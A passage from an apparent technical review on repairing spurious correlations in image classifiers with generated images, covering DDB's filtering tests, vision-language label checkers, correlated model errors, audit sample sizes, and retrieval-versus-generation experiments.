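*Contrastive Visual Data Augmentation* (2025) applies this idea to more than two features. It selects five features for each concept, and LLaVA, a chat model that accepts images, checks each generated image for them. The method discards the image if any feature is missing. If LLaVA recognised each feature 95% of the time when it was present, and its mistakes were independent, this rule would discard about 23% of the images that had all five features. Checking took about a minute per image on one graphics processor, so 1,800 images for the toy dataset would take about 30 hours.

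### How DDB makes its images

A biased classifier can still be a useful judge if the comparison is set up well. The best example comes from Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar, in *DDB*, the version of their work published at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025. The name stands for Diffusion Driven Balancing. Unlike ALIA, DDB keeps the background and replaces the animal. A landbird in a forest becomes a waterbird in the same forest:

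1. Textual inversion learns a new word for each class from 20 to 40 images, preferably from the minority group.
2. A classifier with standard training picks out the images in each class on which it has the lowest error. Most of these should follow the correlation.
3. LangSAM, a model that outlines whatever a text names, makes a mask of the animal.
4. Stable Diffusion repaints the masked area from a prompt containing the new word for the other class.
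5. Two tests decide which images to discard.
6. The classifier trains again on the original and remaining new images, with extra weight on the new ones.

As with RadEdit's edits, the new class label is wrong if the repainting fails, and the extra weight in step 6 makes such mistakes more harmful.

The first test looks at the biased classifier's prediction:

discard if probability of the old class in the new image ≥ average probability of that class in its training images

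If the classifier is still as sure of "landbird" as it usually is for landbirds, the edit probably changed too little. The second test measures attribution, which is how much each pixel contributes to a prediction. The method used here, integrated gradients, follows a straight path from the old image to the new one:

attribution of a pixel = change in the pixel × its average effect on the new class's score along the path

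DDB adds up these values inside the mask and discards the image unless the total exceeds a threshold. If nothing outside the mask had changed, the total would equal the full rise in the new class's score. Counting only the masked pixels excludes any rise caused by accidental changes elsewhere.

Each test can catch failures that the other misses. In one of the paper's examples, Stable Diffusion painted something unusable. The image passed the first test because the prediction changed a lot, but the second test rejected it because the repainted area contributed little to the new class. In another example, the picture hardly changed. It had a high attribution score, but the first test rejected it because the classifier still predicted the old class.

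### Why a biased judge can help here

The CLIP filter in the earlier example compares birds on land with birds on water, so a preference for water affects the result. DDB instead compares each image with an original that has the same background. The forest makes the classifier lean towards "landbird" both before and after the edit. If the probability of "landbird" still drops, the cause is probably the new bird, which must be recognisable enough to outweigh the forest. The bias makes this test harder to pass, so it should make DDB reject good images more often than it accepts bad ones.

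This works only if the classifier has learned something about birds. A classifier that used only the background would give almost the same prediction after every edit, so DDB would discard nearly every edited image.

The tests can also pass images that strengthen the correlation. If the mask is too large and Stable Diffusion paints a puddle under the bird, the biased classifier will treat the puddle as further evidence of a waterbird, and the image would easily pass both tests. Yazdan Parast and colleagues reduce this risk by learning the new word from minority images, so that anything else the word comes to represent is more likely to be land than water. The supplement to their preprint shows this working on CelebA. In some edits meant to produce non-blond women, the mask covered the face as well as the hair, but the repainted face was still a woman's because the word was learned from pictures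 of non-blond women.

On CelebA, the tests could also bring back the problem of the CLIP filter. Of the 12,000 non-blond people whose hair DDB recoloured, 5,125 were women, and blond women are already the largest group in the blond class. A classifier that associates blond hair with women should be more likely to drop the prediction "not blond" for a woman than for a man. The first test would then keep more unneeded blond women and fewer blond men. The paper does not report discarded images by gender, so the size of this effect is unknown.

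### What pruning added

The published paper gives worst-group accuracy with and without the two tests, in per cent:

| Dataset (Yazdan Parast and colleagues) | Standard training | DDB without pruning | DDB with pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.6 | 91.3 | 93.0 |
| CelebA | 42.2 | 81.7 | 85.8 |
| MetaShift | 67.0 | 80.6 | 81.2 |

Pruning helped on all three datasets, by 1.7, 4.1 and 0.6 points, but most of the total improvement came from retraining with unpruned images. On Waterbirds, learning the new word from 40 images instead of 30 lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.0% to 90.3%, a larger drop than leaving out pruning caused.

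The tests discarded a large share of the images:

| Edit (Yazdan Parast and colleagues) | Images edited | Discarded | Share discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird to waterbird | 1,300 | 531 | 41% |
| Waterbird to landbird | 1,112 | 393 | 35% |
| Not blond to blond | 12,000 | 7,439 | 62% |
| Blond to not blond | 2,000 | 869 | 43% |
| Cat to dog | 400 | 134 | 34% |
| Dog to cat | 400 | 299 | 75% |

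(The published table, like the one in the preprint, gives 120,000 edited images of non-blond people. This must be a misprint, because another table in both versions gives 12,000, and the training set contained only 24,267 non-blond people. The two counts for Waterbirds also disagree. This table adds up to 924 discarded images, while another gives 737 for the setting that reached 93%.)

The researchers examined the failures and found that many of the MetaShift photographs labelled "dog" contain a very small dog or none, so the mask sometimes covered something else and Stable Diffusion had nothing suitable to turn into a cat. Many of the non-blond people in CelebA were bald or wore hats, and LangSAM often had trouble finding the hair. The discarded images therefore reflected problems with the original photographs as well as with the generator.

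Pruning also upset the balance between classes. MetaShift started with 400 edits in each direction but ended with 266 new dogs and only 101 new cats. Anyone who filters images to balance groups should count the images that remain in each group and generate more where needed.

DDB needs no group labels for its training images but uses them for validation. The researchers chose their settings to maximise worst-group accuracy on the validation set, and they could also take the minority images for textual inversion from it. In Waterbirds, the validation set has 133 images of waterbirds on land, while the training set has 56. Group labels are useful even without added images. DFR, which retrains only the classifier's last layer on group-labelled validation images, reached 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, about the same as DDB on the first and better on the second. DDB did better on MetaShift,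 with 81.2% against 72.8%.

### Vision-language models as label checkers

DDB's judge has to be trained on the dataset in question, but a general vision-language model can check labels without such training. In *AutoVDC*, Vasa, Ramadwar and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works. They deliberately spoiled about 30% of the annotations in KITTI, a set of street photographs with boxes drawn around cars, people and other objects. An object detector flagged annotations that disagreed with its own predictions, and a vision-language model then checked whether each flagged annotation was wrong.

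| Checker (Vasa and colleagues) | Wrong classes caught (%) | Misplaced boxes caught (%) | Flagged annotations really wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 57 | 1 | 99 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 96 | 65 | 83 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95 | 59 | 84 |
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | 38 | 14 | 89 |
| The same Llama model after fine-tuning | 97 | 90 | 94 |

The last column covers all types of error. The stronger general models were good at spotting a wrong class but much worse at judging whether a box fitted its object. These are all older models, and newer ones may do better. The results are fairly encouraging for the toy dataset, because checking the bird and the background means judging what a picture shows.

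The checkers also removed valid annotations. The fine-tuned model removed 696 of the 758 wrong annotations, along with 46 correct ones. Vasa and colleagues note that the correct annotations it removed are often difficult or ambiguous cases. These could include the rare combinations that a project is trying to add. When they ran the system on the original KITTI test set, without planted errors, it flagged 71 annotations, of which 39 were wrong. False alarms make up a larger share of the flags when the dataset has fewer errors.

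Because planted errors are random, they are easier to detect than a generator's errors. Vasa and colleagues acknowledge that if a dataset repeats the same mistake, the detector can learn it and stop flagging it. Text-derived labels often produce such mistakes. If a generator draws a duck whenever the prompt asks for a landbird on water, a detector trained on those images will learn to label these ducks as landbirds.

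Checkers can also miss errors in images that are hard to classify. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, studied ImageNet-A, a test set of photographs that an older classifier got wrong. A person who labelled a sample without seeing the official labels estimated that 10% of the official labels were wrong, with a margin of error from 5% to 16%. Checking with two vision-language models gave an estimate of only 4.0% and missed most of the errors.

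### Sending only disagreements to people

People can correct what the models miss, but only if someone sends them the right images. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Corrected Labels Learning*, had CLIP and the chat model Qwen2.5-VL label the same images. They accepted the label when both models agreed and asked for a human label when they did not. Every remaining error then comes from images on which the models agreed:

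remaining error rate = share of images with agreement × error rate among them

| Dataset (Li and colleagues, %) | Models agree | Right when they agree | Left for people | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 64 | 99 | 36 | 99 |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 49 | 96 | 51 | 98 |
| CIFAR-100 (tiny photographs) | 44 | 93 | 56 | 97 |
| Tiny ImageNet (small photographs) | 36 | 95 | 64 | 98 |
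| DTD (textures) | 48 | 81 | 52 | 91 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 26 | 82 | 74 | 95 |

The final accuracies follow exactly from the formula, so they hold only if people never make mistakes. Agreement between the models was a good sign that a label was correct on everyday photographs, but on textures and satellite images the models were wrong in almost one in five cases where they agreed. EuroSAT reached 95% accuracy only because people labelled three-quarters of it.

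Adding a third model did not reliably help. When Li and colleagues accepted any label that two of three models agreed on, people had fewer images to label. The accuracy of a classifier trained on the resulting labels barely changed on CIFAR-100 and DTD but fell from 94.7% to 74.2% on Caltech-101. Li and colleagues suggest that, with three models, two were more likely to agree on a wrong label.

Another way to choose images for review is to ask a second model how likely each label is to be wrong. *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with several models from 2024 and sent the most suspicious labels to people. On most datasets, the resulting classifier was less than two percentage points from the accuracy of one trained on fully human-labelled data, and the method reduced human work by up to 90%. Results were usually best when one model assigned the labels and another checked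 them, although using the same model for both was often nearly as good. Asking the checker to reason step by step helped more than asking the labeller to do so.

All these figures are averages over whole datasets. None of the three studies reports how often models wrongly agree on a minority group.

### Why agreement can be weak evidence

Checking labels with a second model helps only if it doesn't always make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each model accepts 20% of wrong labels. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% of wrong labels will pass both checks, compared with 20% if they make exactly the same mistakes.

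Models often get the same cases wrong. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) examines two AI agents in a triage task, each wrong in just under 20% of 82,332 cases. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong in 3.8% of cases, but both were wrong in 13.4%. When the first agent was wrong, the second was also wrong 69% of the time. More than half of the system's errors occurred where the agents agreed, so reviewing only disagreements would have missed them.

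Using better models may not solve the problem of shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in one large collection of results, when two language models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with about 13% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities improve. Both studies concern language models, but vision-language models that learned from similar web images may share mistakes for similar reasons.

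When two scorers share a bias, requiring both to approve an image can lower the share of correct images. The scorer that keeps 50% of the waterbirds on land and 90% of those on water reduces the correct share from 60% to 45%. Suppose a second scorer with the same preference must also approve the images the first one keeps. If the two are independent apart from this preference, 150 images on land and 324 on water pass both, and the correct share falls to 32%. If the second scorer makes exactly the same choices as the first, the share stays at 45%.

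When many models' predictions differ from a label, that is better evidence that the label is wrong, but it isn't proof either. Guo ran 66 classifiers on ImageNet's validation images, which people have relabelled twice. Of the images where all 66 predictions differed from the label, 61% were mislabelled, compared with 11.1% of all images. The other 39% were labelled correctly, and could include a duck in a forest if all 66 classifiers relied on backgrounds.

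A second check is most useful when it cannot make the same mistake as the first. A person, or a model that detects and locates water in the picture, is a better check on CLIP than another version of CLIP.

### How many images to audit

People can also check a random sample from each group. Unlike a review of disagreements, this includes images that raised no suspicion, where errors can remain. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) audits items that nearly all models answered against their label, then uses a control sample to estimate the error rate in the rest. For POPE, a set of questions about which objects a picture contains, that estimate was 5.4%.

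The size of the audit depends on the error rate that someone wants to rule out. If a share p of a group's labels is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen images is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, this chance must be at most 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3 / p

So 59 images without an error are enough to conclude that fewer than 5% of the labels are wrong. If the audit does find errors, it needs to be larger:

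| Error rate to rule out | No errors found | One error found | Two errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 images | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

These sample sizes are for large groups. In a group of only 900 images, somewhat smaller samples are enough for the stricter limits, because the audit covers a substantial part of the group. The auditor should choose the size in advance, because adding images until the result looks good would make the stated confidence wrong. An auditor who finds one error in 59 images can conclude only that the error rate is below about 8%.

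Each group needs its own sample. Suppose that 10% of the 900 new waterbirds on land have the wrong label and that everything else in the enlarged toy dataset of 3,800 images is correct. A sample of 59 from the whole dataset would include only about 14 images from that group and would have a 24% chance of containing no errors. If all 59 images came from that group, the chance would be 0.2%.

Auditing all four groups this way takes 236 images, or about 40 minutes at ten seconds each. The sample should come from the images that passed the filter, since those go into training. For each image, the auditor should write down the type of bird and the background without seeing the prompt, then compare these answers with the recorded labels.

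Auditors miss errors too. In part of another benchmark, ImageNet-Hard, the person in Guo's study found wrong labels in 41% of the images. Correcting for missed errors raised the estimate to 57%, so that person had caught roughly seven in ten of the wrong labels. If someone who checked 59 waterbirds on land and found no errors were equally likely to miss them, the audit would rule out an error rate of 7% or more, rather than 5% or more.

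## What retraining experiments show

An audit can confirm that the added images match their labels, but finding out whether a classifier learns anything useful from them requires training with and without the images and testing both classifiers on real photographs. Generated images often look valuable when compared with an unchanged training set, but much less so when compared with real photographs found by a search or with a training method that gives more weight to the rare images already in the set.

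### Generating an aircraft or finding a photograph of one

A text-to-image model learns from captioned photographs, so someone who needs pictures of an Airbus A320 can either prompt the model for them or search its training data. Geng and colleagues compared the two approaches. They argue that generated images cannot contain more information than the training data, because they derive entirely from it. They also found that earlier experiments that seemed to favour generation had compared generated images of the relevant classes with a huge general collection of real images. The advantage could therefore have come from choosing relevant images.

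Generated images could help a classifier even if they contain no information beyond the generator's own training data, because a classifier never extracts everything its training images contain. For example, a generator could combine familiar things in new ways. Geng and colleagues themselves suggest using generators for combinations that are rare or missing in the training data.

In their experiment, the language model Llama 2 wrote captions for each class and Stable Diffusion 1.5 turned them into pictures. The photographs were retrieved from LAION-2B, the generator's training data. The researchers cut down both sets with the same kind of CLIP filter, then fine-tuned (continued training) a CLIP image network on one set or the other. This network had also been trained on LAION-2B, so even the retrieved photographs came from its earlier training data.

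The researchers measured accuracy on real test images in two ways. For zero-shot accuracy, the fine-tuned network classified the test images without training on any of the benchmark's images. For linear-probe accuracy, they froze the network and trained a new last layer on the benchmark's real training images. The linear probe measures how useful the network's internal features are, even if the network can't yet name the classes well by itself.

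The experiments covered five tasks: classifying ImageNet's 1,000 classes, textures, aircraft models, car models and flowers. On all five, retrieved photographs did at least as well as the same number of generated images. Adding 110,000 generated images raised zero-shot accuracy on textures from 56.3% to 59.6%, but adding more reduced it. Generated images sometimes lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, cars and flowers, while retrieved photographs did not lower accuracy in any setting.

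Generation helped most on aircraft, where its disadvantage was also easiest to see:

| Images used for fine-tuning (Geng and colleagues) | Linear-probe accuracy on aircraft (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 64.9 |
| 139,000 generated | 68.7 |
| 250,000 generated | 70.7 |
| 500,000 generated | about 72 |
| 15,000 retrieved | about 72 |
| 139,000 retrieved | 82.7 |

Matching 15,000 retrieved images took about 500,000 generated ones, or 33 times as many. The filter keeps only 30% of the generator's output, so getting 500,000 usable images means generating about 1.7 million, which would take some 20 hours on 64 graphics processors at the speed the researchers report. Applying the same ratio to all 139,000 photographs, they estimate that a match would take nearly 5 million filtered images. But in the table, doubling the generated set added about two points, and at that rate reaching 82.7% would take about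 20 million.

The two networks that matched at 72% still differed in zero-shot accuracy. The one fine-tuned on 15,000 photographs reached 39.5%, while the one fine-tuned on 500,000 generated images reached 28.9%. Geng and colleagues suggest that the generated pictures look enough like aircraft to improve the network's general features, but get too many details wrong to teach it the individual aircraft models. For example, an A320 should have one engine under each wing, but the generated ones often did not.

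Adding generated images to the full set of retrieved aircraft images significantly lowered accuracy.

Caption search may work unusually well for aircraft because people who photograph them often name the exact model, whereas a combination like a waterbird in a forest has no such name.

### Artefacts or wrong content?

Generated images differ from photographs in their artefacts, such as blurred edges, and in their content, such as the number of engines. To find out which difference causes the harm, Geng and colleagues made a set of images with the generator's artefacts but mostly correct content. They ran the retrieved photographs through Img2Img, ALIA's editing method, but with a prompt that named only the class, so that the subject would stay the same.

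They repeated this at ten strengths, from 0.1 to 1, and fine-tuned a network on each set. At a strength of 0.5, the pictures had heavy artefacts, but the aircraft still had the right engines. From 0.6 upwards, errors appeared in details such as engines and wheels.

Even the weakest processing lowered accuracy on aircraft, which shows that artefacts made the processed photographs less useful than the originals. On ImageNet, accuracy did not fall much until the strength reached 0.5, probably because a cat is still recognisable when its whiskers are blurred.

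At a strength of 0.5, the processed photographs were significantly better for training than images generated from scratch, so artefacts cannot explain the whole gap. The content of the generated images must also have been a problem. Aircraft photographs worked better than generated images even when they were processed so strongly that their details were wrong. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is because the processed photographs kept the composition of real ones, such as where the aircraft sits in the picture.

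The experiment only roughly separates the loss caused by artefacts from the loss caused by missing content. Noise erases real details as well as adding artefacts, so some of the loss attributed to artefacts may come from missing content. The reverse error is also possible, because redrawing a half-noised photograph may leave milder artefacts than drawing from nothing.

One proposed remedy for source shortcuts is to pass real training images through the generator, so that every image carries the generator's marks. All the images in this experiment had been through the generator, so a source shortcut could not have caused the losses. The remedy would therefore cause losses of its own on tasks that depend on small details, which may include telling a waterbird from a landbird by its feet and bill.

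CLIP scores did not reveal the problem. On average, the filtered generated images scored at least as high as the filtered photographs. Three obviously wrong generated images of a "flute" scored between 0.263 and 0.285, while a score of 0.249 was enough to put a retrieved image in the top 30% for that class.

Geng and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5, and retrieved images gave better results than generated ones in each case. All three versions are old because the comparison requires a generator whose training data is public. They fine-tuned only CLIP models and measured accuracy, leaving robustness and fairness to later work. Their results therefore don't show whether retrieved or generated images would improve accuracy more for the worst group in Waterbirds.

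### A small ImageNet and a large one

In an earlier study, *Image Retrieval Outperforms Diffusion Models on Data Augmentation*, Burg et al. (2023) compared the same two sources. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on a random tenth of ImageNet, about 127,000 photographs, and then doubled the set with new images. They tried ten ways of producing images with Stable Diffusion 1.4, including plain prompts, varied prompts and several methods of tuning the generator on the training photographs. For retrieval, they searched LAION-5B for the images closest to each class name. They repeated the main comparisons on all of ImageNet and on Caltech256, a smaller set of everyday objects.

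| Images added (Burg et al., accuracy in %) | A tenth of ImageNet | All of ImageNet | Caltech256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 76.1 | 59.3 |
| Generated from varied prompts | 60.9 | 78.7 | 68.2 |
| Generated by the best tuned model | 61.2 | 78.8 | 68.1 |
| Retrieved | 62.6 | 79.0 | 68.4 |
| More ImageNet photographs | 70.2 | – | – |

On the small ImageNet set, retrieval beat the best generator by 1.4 points, with standard errors of 0.1 and 0.2. Matching it would have taken roughly four to five times as many generated images. On the other two datasets, the differences of 0.2 and 0.3 points are no larger than the uncertainty. The results therefore clearly support the paper's title only when training data is scarce. Elsewhere, the case for retrieval is that it takes less time and computing power. Retrieving the images for the small set took 28.5 hours on an ordinary computer, mostly for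 downloading, while generating them took 867 hours of graphics-processor time.

The last row of the table shows that adding the same number of extra photographs from ImageNet gave a gain of 13 points, compared with 5.4 for retrieved images and 4.0 for the best generated ones. Retrieved images can come from the wrong class ("papillon" is a breed of dog, but also the French word for butterfly), and they can differ in style from the test photographs. Generated images have the same problems. When Burg et al. prompted Stable Diffusion for desktop computers, it generated modern ones, while ImageNet contains much older ones. After tuning on ImageNet's photographs, the generator produced older computers.

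Burg et al. left ten of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and five of the Caltech256 classes out of the comparison because the search did not return enough images for them. This favoured retrieval, since a generator is most useful where a search finds too few images. Someone repairing a spurious correlation also needs images that are scarce, and can't leave out the rare groups.

Geng and colleagues cite one comparison in which generated images gave better results than retrieved ones. In 2023, Zhou, Sahak and Ba tuned Stable Diffusion on real medical images and trained a classifier on the images it generated. That classifier outperformed one trained on medical images retrieved from LAION. The result makes sense if a web collection like LAION contains few suitable medical images. The generator also had an advantage because it had been tuned on real ones.

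### Newer generators, worse training images

Better generators don't necessarily close the gap, because images that look better to people aren't always better for training. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) generated 130,000 images for 100 ImageNet classes with each of four Stable Diffusion models, using only the class name as the prompt. A classifier trained on images from version 1.5 reached 59.2% accuracy on real photographs, compared with 55.9% for version 2.1 and 52.8% for XL, the newest of the three. The paper suggests that accuracy fell because the newer models' images are less varied.

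*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) found the same trend across a wider range of generators. Classifiers trained only on images from newer generators were consistently less accurate on real photographs. The newer images were individually more realistic and followed their prompts better, but as a set they were less like the range of real photographs.

These results don't transfer directly to fixing spurious correlations. In both experiments, the classifier trained only on generated images, whereas a project repairing a dataset adds generated images to real ones. Such a project also depends more on whether the generator follows the prompt. A newer model that reliably puts a duck in a forest could be more useful than an older one that produces more varied images but keeps adding ponds, though neither experiment tested this.

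*LoFT* (2025) is more favourable to generation. Fine-tuning CLIP on generated images raised its ImageNet accuracy from 66.6% to between 69% and 70% when the prompts gave the class name. Guiding the generator with a few real photographs of each class improved the images considerably, and CLIP models trained on them easily beat models trained on those photographs alone. This is a good reason to use a generator when there are only 16 photographs of a class. However, the generator had learned from a huge collection of images, and the classifier trained on only 16 photographs per class had no comparable help. Retrieval would also provide such help, so the result isn't evidence against it.

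A brief literature search found no repeat of the retrieval comparison with a generator from 2025 or 2026, although one may exist. Most developers of recent generators keep their training data secret, so outsiders cannot retrieve images from it. Researchers could still compare a recent generator with retrieval from any public collection. This would show which images to add to a training set, but not whether the generator adds information beyond its own training data.

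### When added images make the rare classes worse

Adding images can also do harm. In *When Generative Augmentation Hurts*, Gupta and Brown (2026) used photographs of 37 cat and dog breeds. They cut three breeds to 20 training images each and five breeds to 50 each, and left about 155 for each of the others. Then they added 500 images to each of the eight rare breeds and measured the gap between the classifier's average accuracy on common breeds and on rare ones.

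Gupta and Brown compared two kinds of image generator. The first, FastGAN, is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They trained a separate FastGAN for each rare breed, using only that breed's 20 or 50 photographs. For the second, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the same photographs with LoRA and prompted it with the breed's name.

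| Images added to each rare breed (Gupta and Brown) | Rare breeds (%) | Common breeds (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 93.8 | 12.8 |
| 500 rotated, recoloured or blurred copies | 79.1 | 93.9 | 14.8 |
| 500 from FastGAN | 77.8 | 93.3 | 15.4 |
| 250 from each generator | 80.7 | 93.7 | 12.9 |
| 500 from tuned Stable Diffusion | 82.7 | 93.8 | 11.1 |

Adding images from FastGAN widened the gap. For the breeds with 20 photographs, the generated images fell into two or three tight clusters away from the real ones, a sign of mode collapse, where a generator keeps producing a few kinds of image. Adding 500 of these to a breed's 20 photographs made them 96% of its training images and gave the breed more than three times as many images as a common one. Gupta and Brown did not try adding fewer images, which might have done less damage.

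A source shortcut could have contributed. Only the rare breeds had generated images, so the classifier could have learned to associate FastGAN's visual style with rare breeds and ordinary photographs with common ones. The test contained only ordinary photographs. Gupta and Brown did not test this explanation.

Over three training runs with different random seeds, the effect of FastGAN was statistically significant (p = 0.013), but the improvement with Stable Diffusion was not (p = 0.354). Gupta and Brown call the Stable Diffusion result a promising trend. With only three runs, however, a realistic improvement was unlikely to reach significance. Given how much the results varied, the gap would have had to shrink by about 6 points. Reliably detecting the observed 1.7-point improvement would take roughly 20 runs.

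These percentages also come from small numbers of photographs. The test set has about 40 images of each breed, or 320 for the eight rare ones, so Stable Diffusion's gain is about five more correct photographs and FastGAN's loss is about ten. All three runs used the same test images. They apparently used the same generated images too, so the low p-value for FastGAN is little evidence of what would happen if someone trained FastGAN again.

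The failure of FastGAN is weak evidence against text-guided tools. FastGAN takes no prompt and had to learn what a Birman looks like from 20 photographs, whereas Stable Diffusion had already learned from an enormous number of captioned images. FastGAN's task was also easier than breaking a spurious correlation, because the pictures had to show the right breed but not any particular background. Still, with text-guided tools too, generating enough images to balance the classes, or even more, doesn't guarantee an improvement. Tuning a text-to-image model on a small group can also produce too little variety, as it did when DreamBooth generated a narrow range of girls' faces for UTKFace.

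### Leaving out the cheaper remedy

Gupta and Brown did not test reweighting, which requires no new images. Their closest test used 500 altered copies of the same 20 photographs, which mainly make those photographs count for more. Many studies of generated images include a reweighting baseline, and it often changes the conclusion.

*Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called SCGS. For each training image that a standard classifier gets wrong, SCGS makes a heat map of the area responsible for the mistake. If the classifier took a landbird for a waterbird because of the lake, the heat map should mark the lake. Stable Diffusion then keeps that area and repaints the rest of the picture, using the correct class as the prompt, which should produce another landbird on a lake.

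The experiments compared SCGS with Just Train Twice (JTT). Both methods start with a standard classifier's mistakes. JTT simply trains a second classifier with extra weight on the images the first one got wrong.

| Worst-group accuracy in % (Li, Nie and colleagues) | MetaShift | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 62.2 | 68.8 | 45.6 |
| SCGS (generated images) | 75.3 | 77.9 | 69.6 |
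| JTT (reweighting) | 66.2 | 86.4 | 81.5 |
| JTT and SCGS together | 78.4 | 88.3 | 82.5 |
| Group DRO, true group labels | 66.0 | 90.6 | 86.3 |

Training with the generated images scored 9 points higher than standard training on Waterbirds and 24 points higher on CelebA, but 8.5 and 11.9 points lower than JTT. Adding the images to JTT gained 1.9 and 1.0 points on these datasets, which is within or close to the variation between runs. On MetaShift, it gained 12.2 points.

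Other studies of generated images show a similar contrast. The next table gives the difference in worst-group accuracy between training on each study's generated images and two alternatives, calculated from that study's results. The second figure in each cell compares the generated images with the method in brackets, which uses no new images.

| Study | Waterbirds: standard training / other method | CelebA: standard training / other method |
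|---|---|---|
| Li, Nie and colleagues (JTT) | +9.1 / −8.5 | +24.0 / −11.9 |
| Zhao and colleagues (group DRO with automatic labels) | +53.0 / −2.2 | +33.3 / −2.1 |
| Basu and colleagues (group DRO) | +24.4 / −3.3 | +36.3 / −4.8 |
| Yazdan Parast and colleagues (DFR) | +18.4 / +0.1 | +43.6 / −2.5 |
| Basu and colleagues, severe versions (group DRO) | +55.2 / +60.7 | +50.1 / +54.6 |

The second figures in each cell suggest that generating images was usually unnecessary on the ordinary versions of these two datasets, although the first figures alone would make it look like a great success. The exception is the last row, where 99.9% of the training images followed the correlation and there were hardly any rare images to reweight. The MetaShift result also suggests that generation helps more when images are scarce. The version that Li, Nie and colleagues used has only 1,664 images, and their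 generated images beat JTT there by 9.1 points. Burg et al. likewise found that new images help most when the original set is small.

### Hidden group labels

A method such as DDB can train without group labels but still need them for validation, because researchers often choose the learning rate, number of added images and filtering threshold that give the best worst-group accuracy on the validation images.

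Without such labels, a user can't tune the method in the same way and may not reach the published accuracy. A user who has the labels could train on them instead, as DFR does. A fair comparison therefore gives every method the same labels and a similar number of tuning attempts.

Small validation groups also make the choice of settings unreliable. Suppose a group has ten validation images and a researcher tries 20 settings, each of which would correctly classify 85% of such images in the long run. Each setting has a 20% chance of getting all ten right. If their errors are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one setting scores 100%. The researcher would pick that setting even though it is no better than the others. Reporting its accuracy on separate test images avoids the inflated figure, but the validation images would still not have helped the researcher choose.

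### Few benchmarks and few test photographs

Repeating the training shows how much results vary with the random seed, but not how much they depend on the test photographs, because every run uses the same ones. On CelebA, classifiers are often least accurate on the 180 blond men in the test set. If a classifier gets 85% of them right, the choice of photographs alone gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way. Two classifiers tested on the same photographs can be compared more precisely, but this requires counting the photographs that each gets right and the other gets wrong, and papers seldom report those counts.

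Many studies also use the same few datasets. In Waterbirds and CelebA, researchers know the spurious feature in advance and can describe it in a word or two, which suits tools that work through text. A method can do well on both datasets and still miss a spurious feature that no caption mentions, such as a scanner mark.

The test images may also contain spurious features that nobody has labelled. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, studied four photo collections that researchers use to measure gender bias in vision-language models. They trained a simple classifier to predict a person's gender from only a list of the objects in the picture. It was right 71% to 81% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. With the person blacked out, predictions from the background alone were right 58% to 66% of the time.

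They then changed these features slightly and measured the bias of existing models again. Blacking out 10% of the objects changed the bias score of one chat model, LLaVA-OneVision, by 20% on average. Slightly blurring the background changed its score on one collection by 166%. These percentages are relative to the original score, so they can be large when that score is small. Changing the brightness, which was only weakly linked with gender, had little effect, so the models were probably not just reacting to any change in the picture.

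The same problem could affect worst-group accuracy, which Hirota and colleagues did not study. Blond men in CelebA may differ from blond women in their clothing or backgrounds. If added images teach a classifier to use one of those differences, accuracy on blond men could rise without the classifier recognising blond hair any better. Hirota and colleagues recommend reporting how much a bias score changes when such features change. A similar check on a retrained classifier would show whether its gain remains when backgrounds are blurred.

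### Tests that come from the same generator

When real photographs of a rare group are scarce, researchers may generate the test images too. A classifier trained on images from the same generator may then score well by recognising how that generator draws a duck. The score will also be too high if the generator makes the same mistake in both sets. For example, if it draws ducks when the prompt asks for landbirds, the classifier can learn to label those ducks as landbirds, and the test will count that label as correct.

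Two methods can rank differently on generated and real test images. In experiments by Qraitem and colleagues, adding the balanced set worked better than uniform balancing on the worst-performing group of generated animals, but worse on the worst-performing group of real ones.

Using a different generator for the test images would remove some of the shared quirks, but generators trained on similar web images may also share correlations. Edited test images also need to be checked, for example with a second classifier, as Pérez-García and colleagues did for their edited X-rays. Hirota and colleagues avoided generative editing because it can introduce new biases, and instead used simple operations such as blurring, masking and shifting colours. These can remove or weaken a background, but they can't put a waterbird in a forest, so testing that combination still requires real photographs of it.
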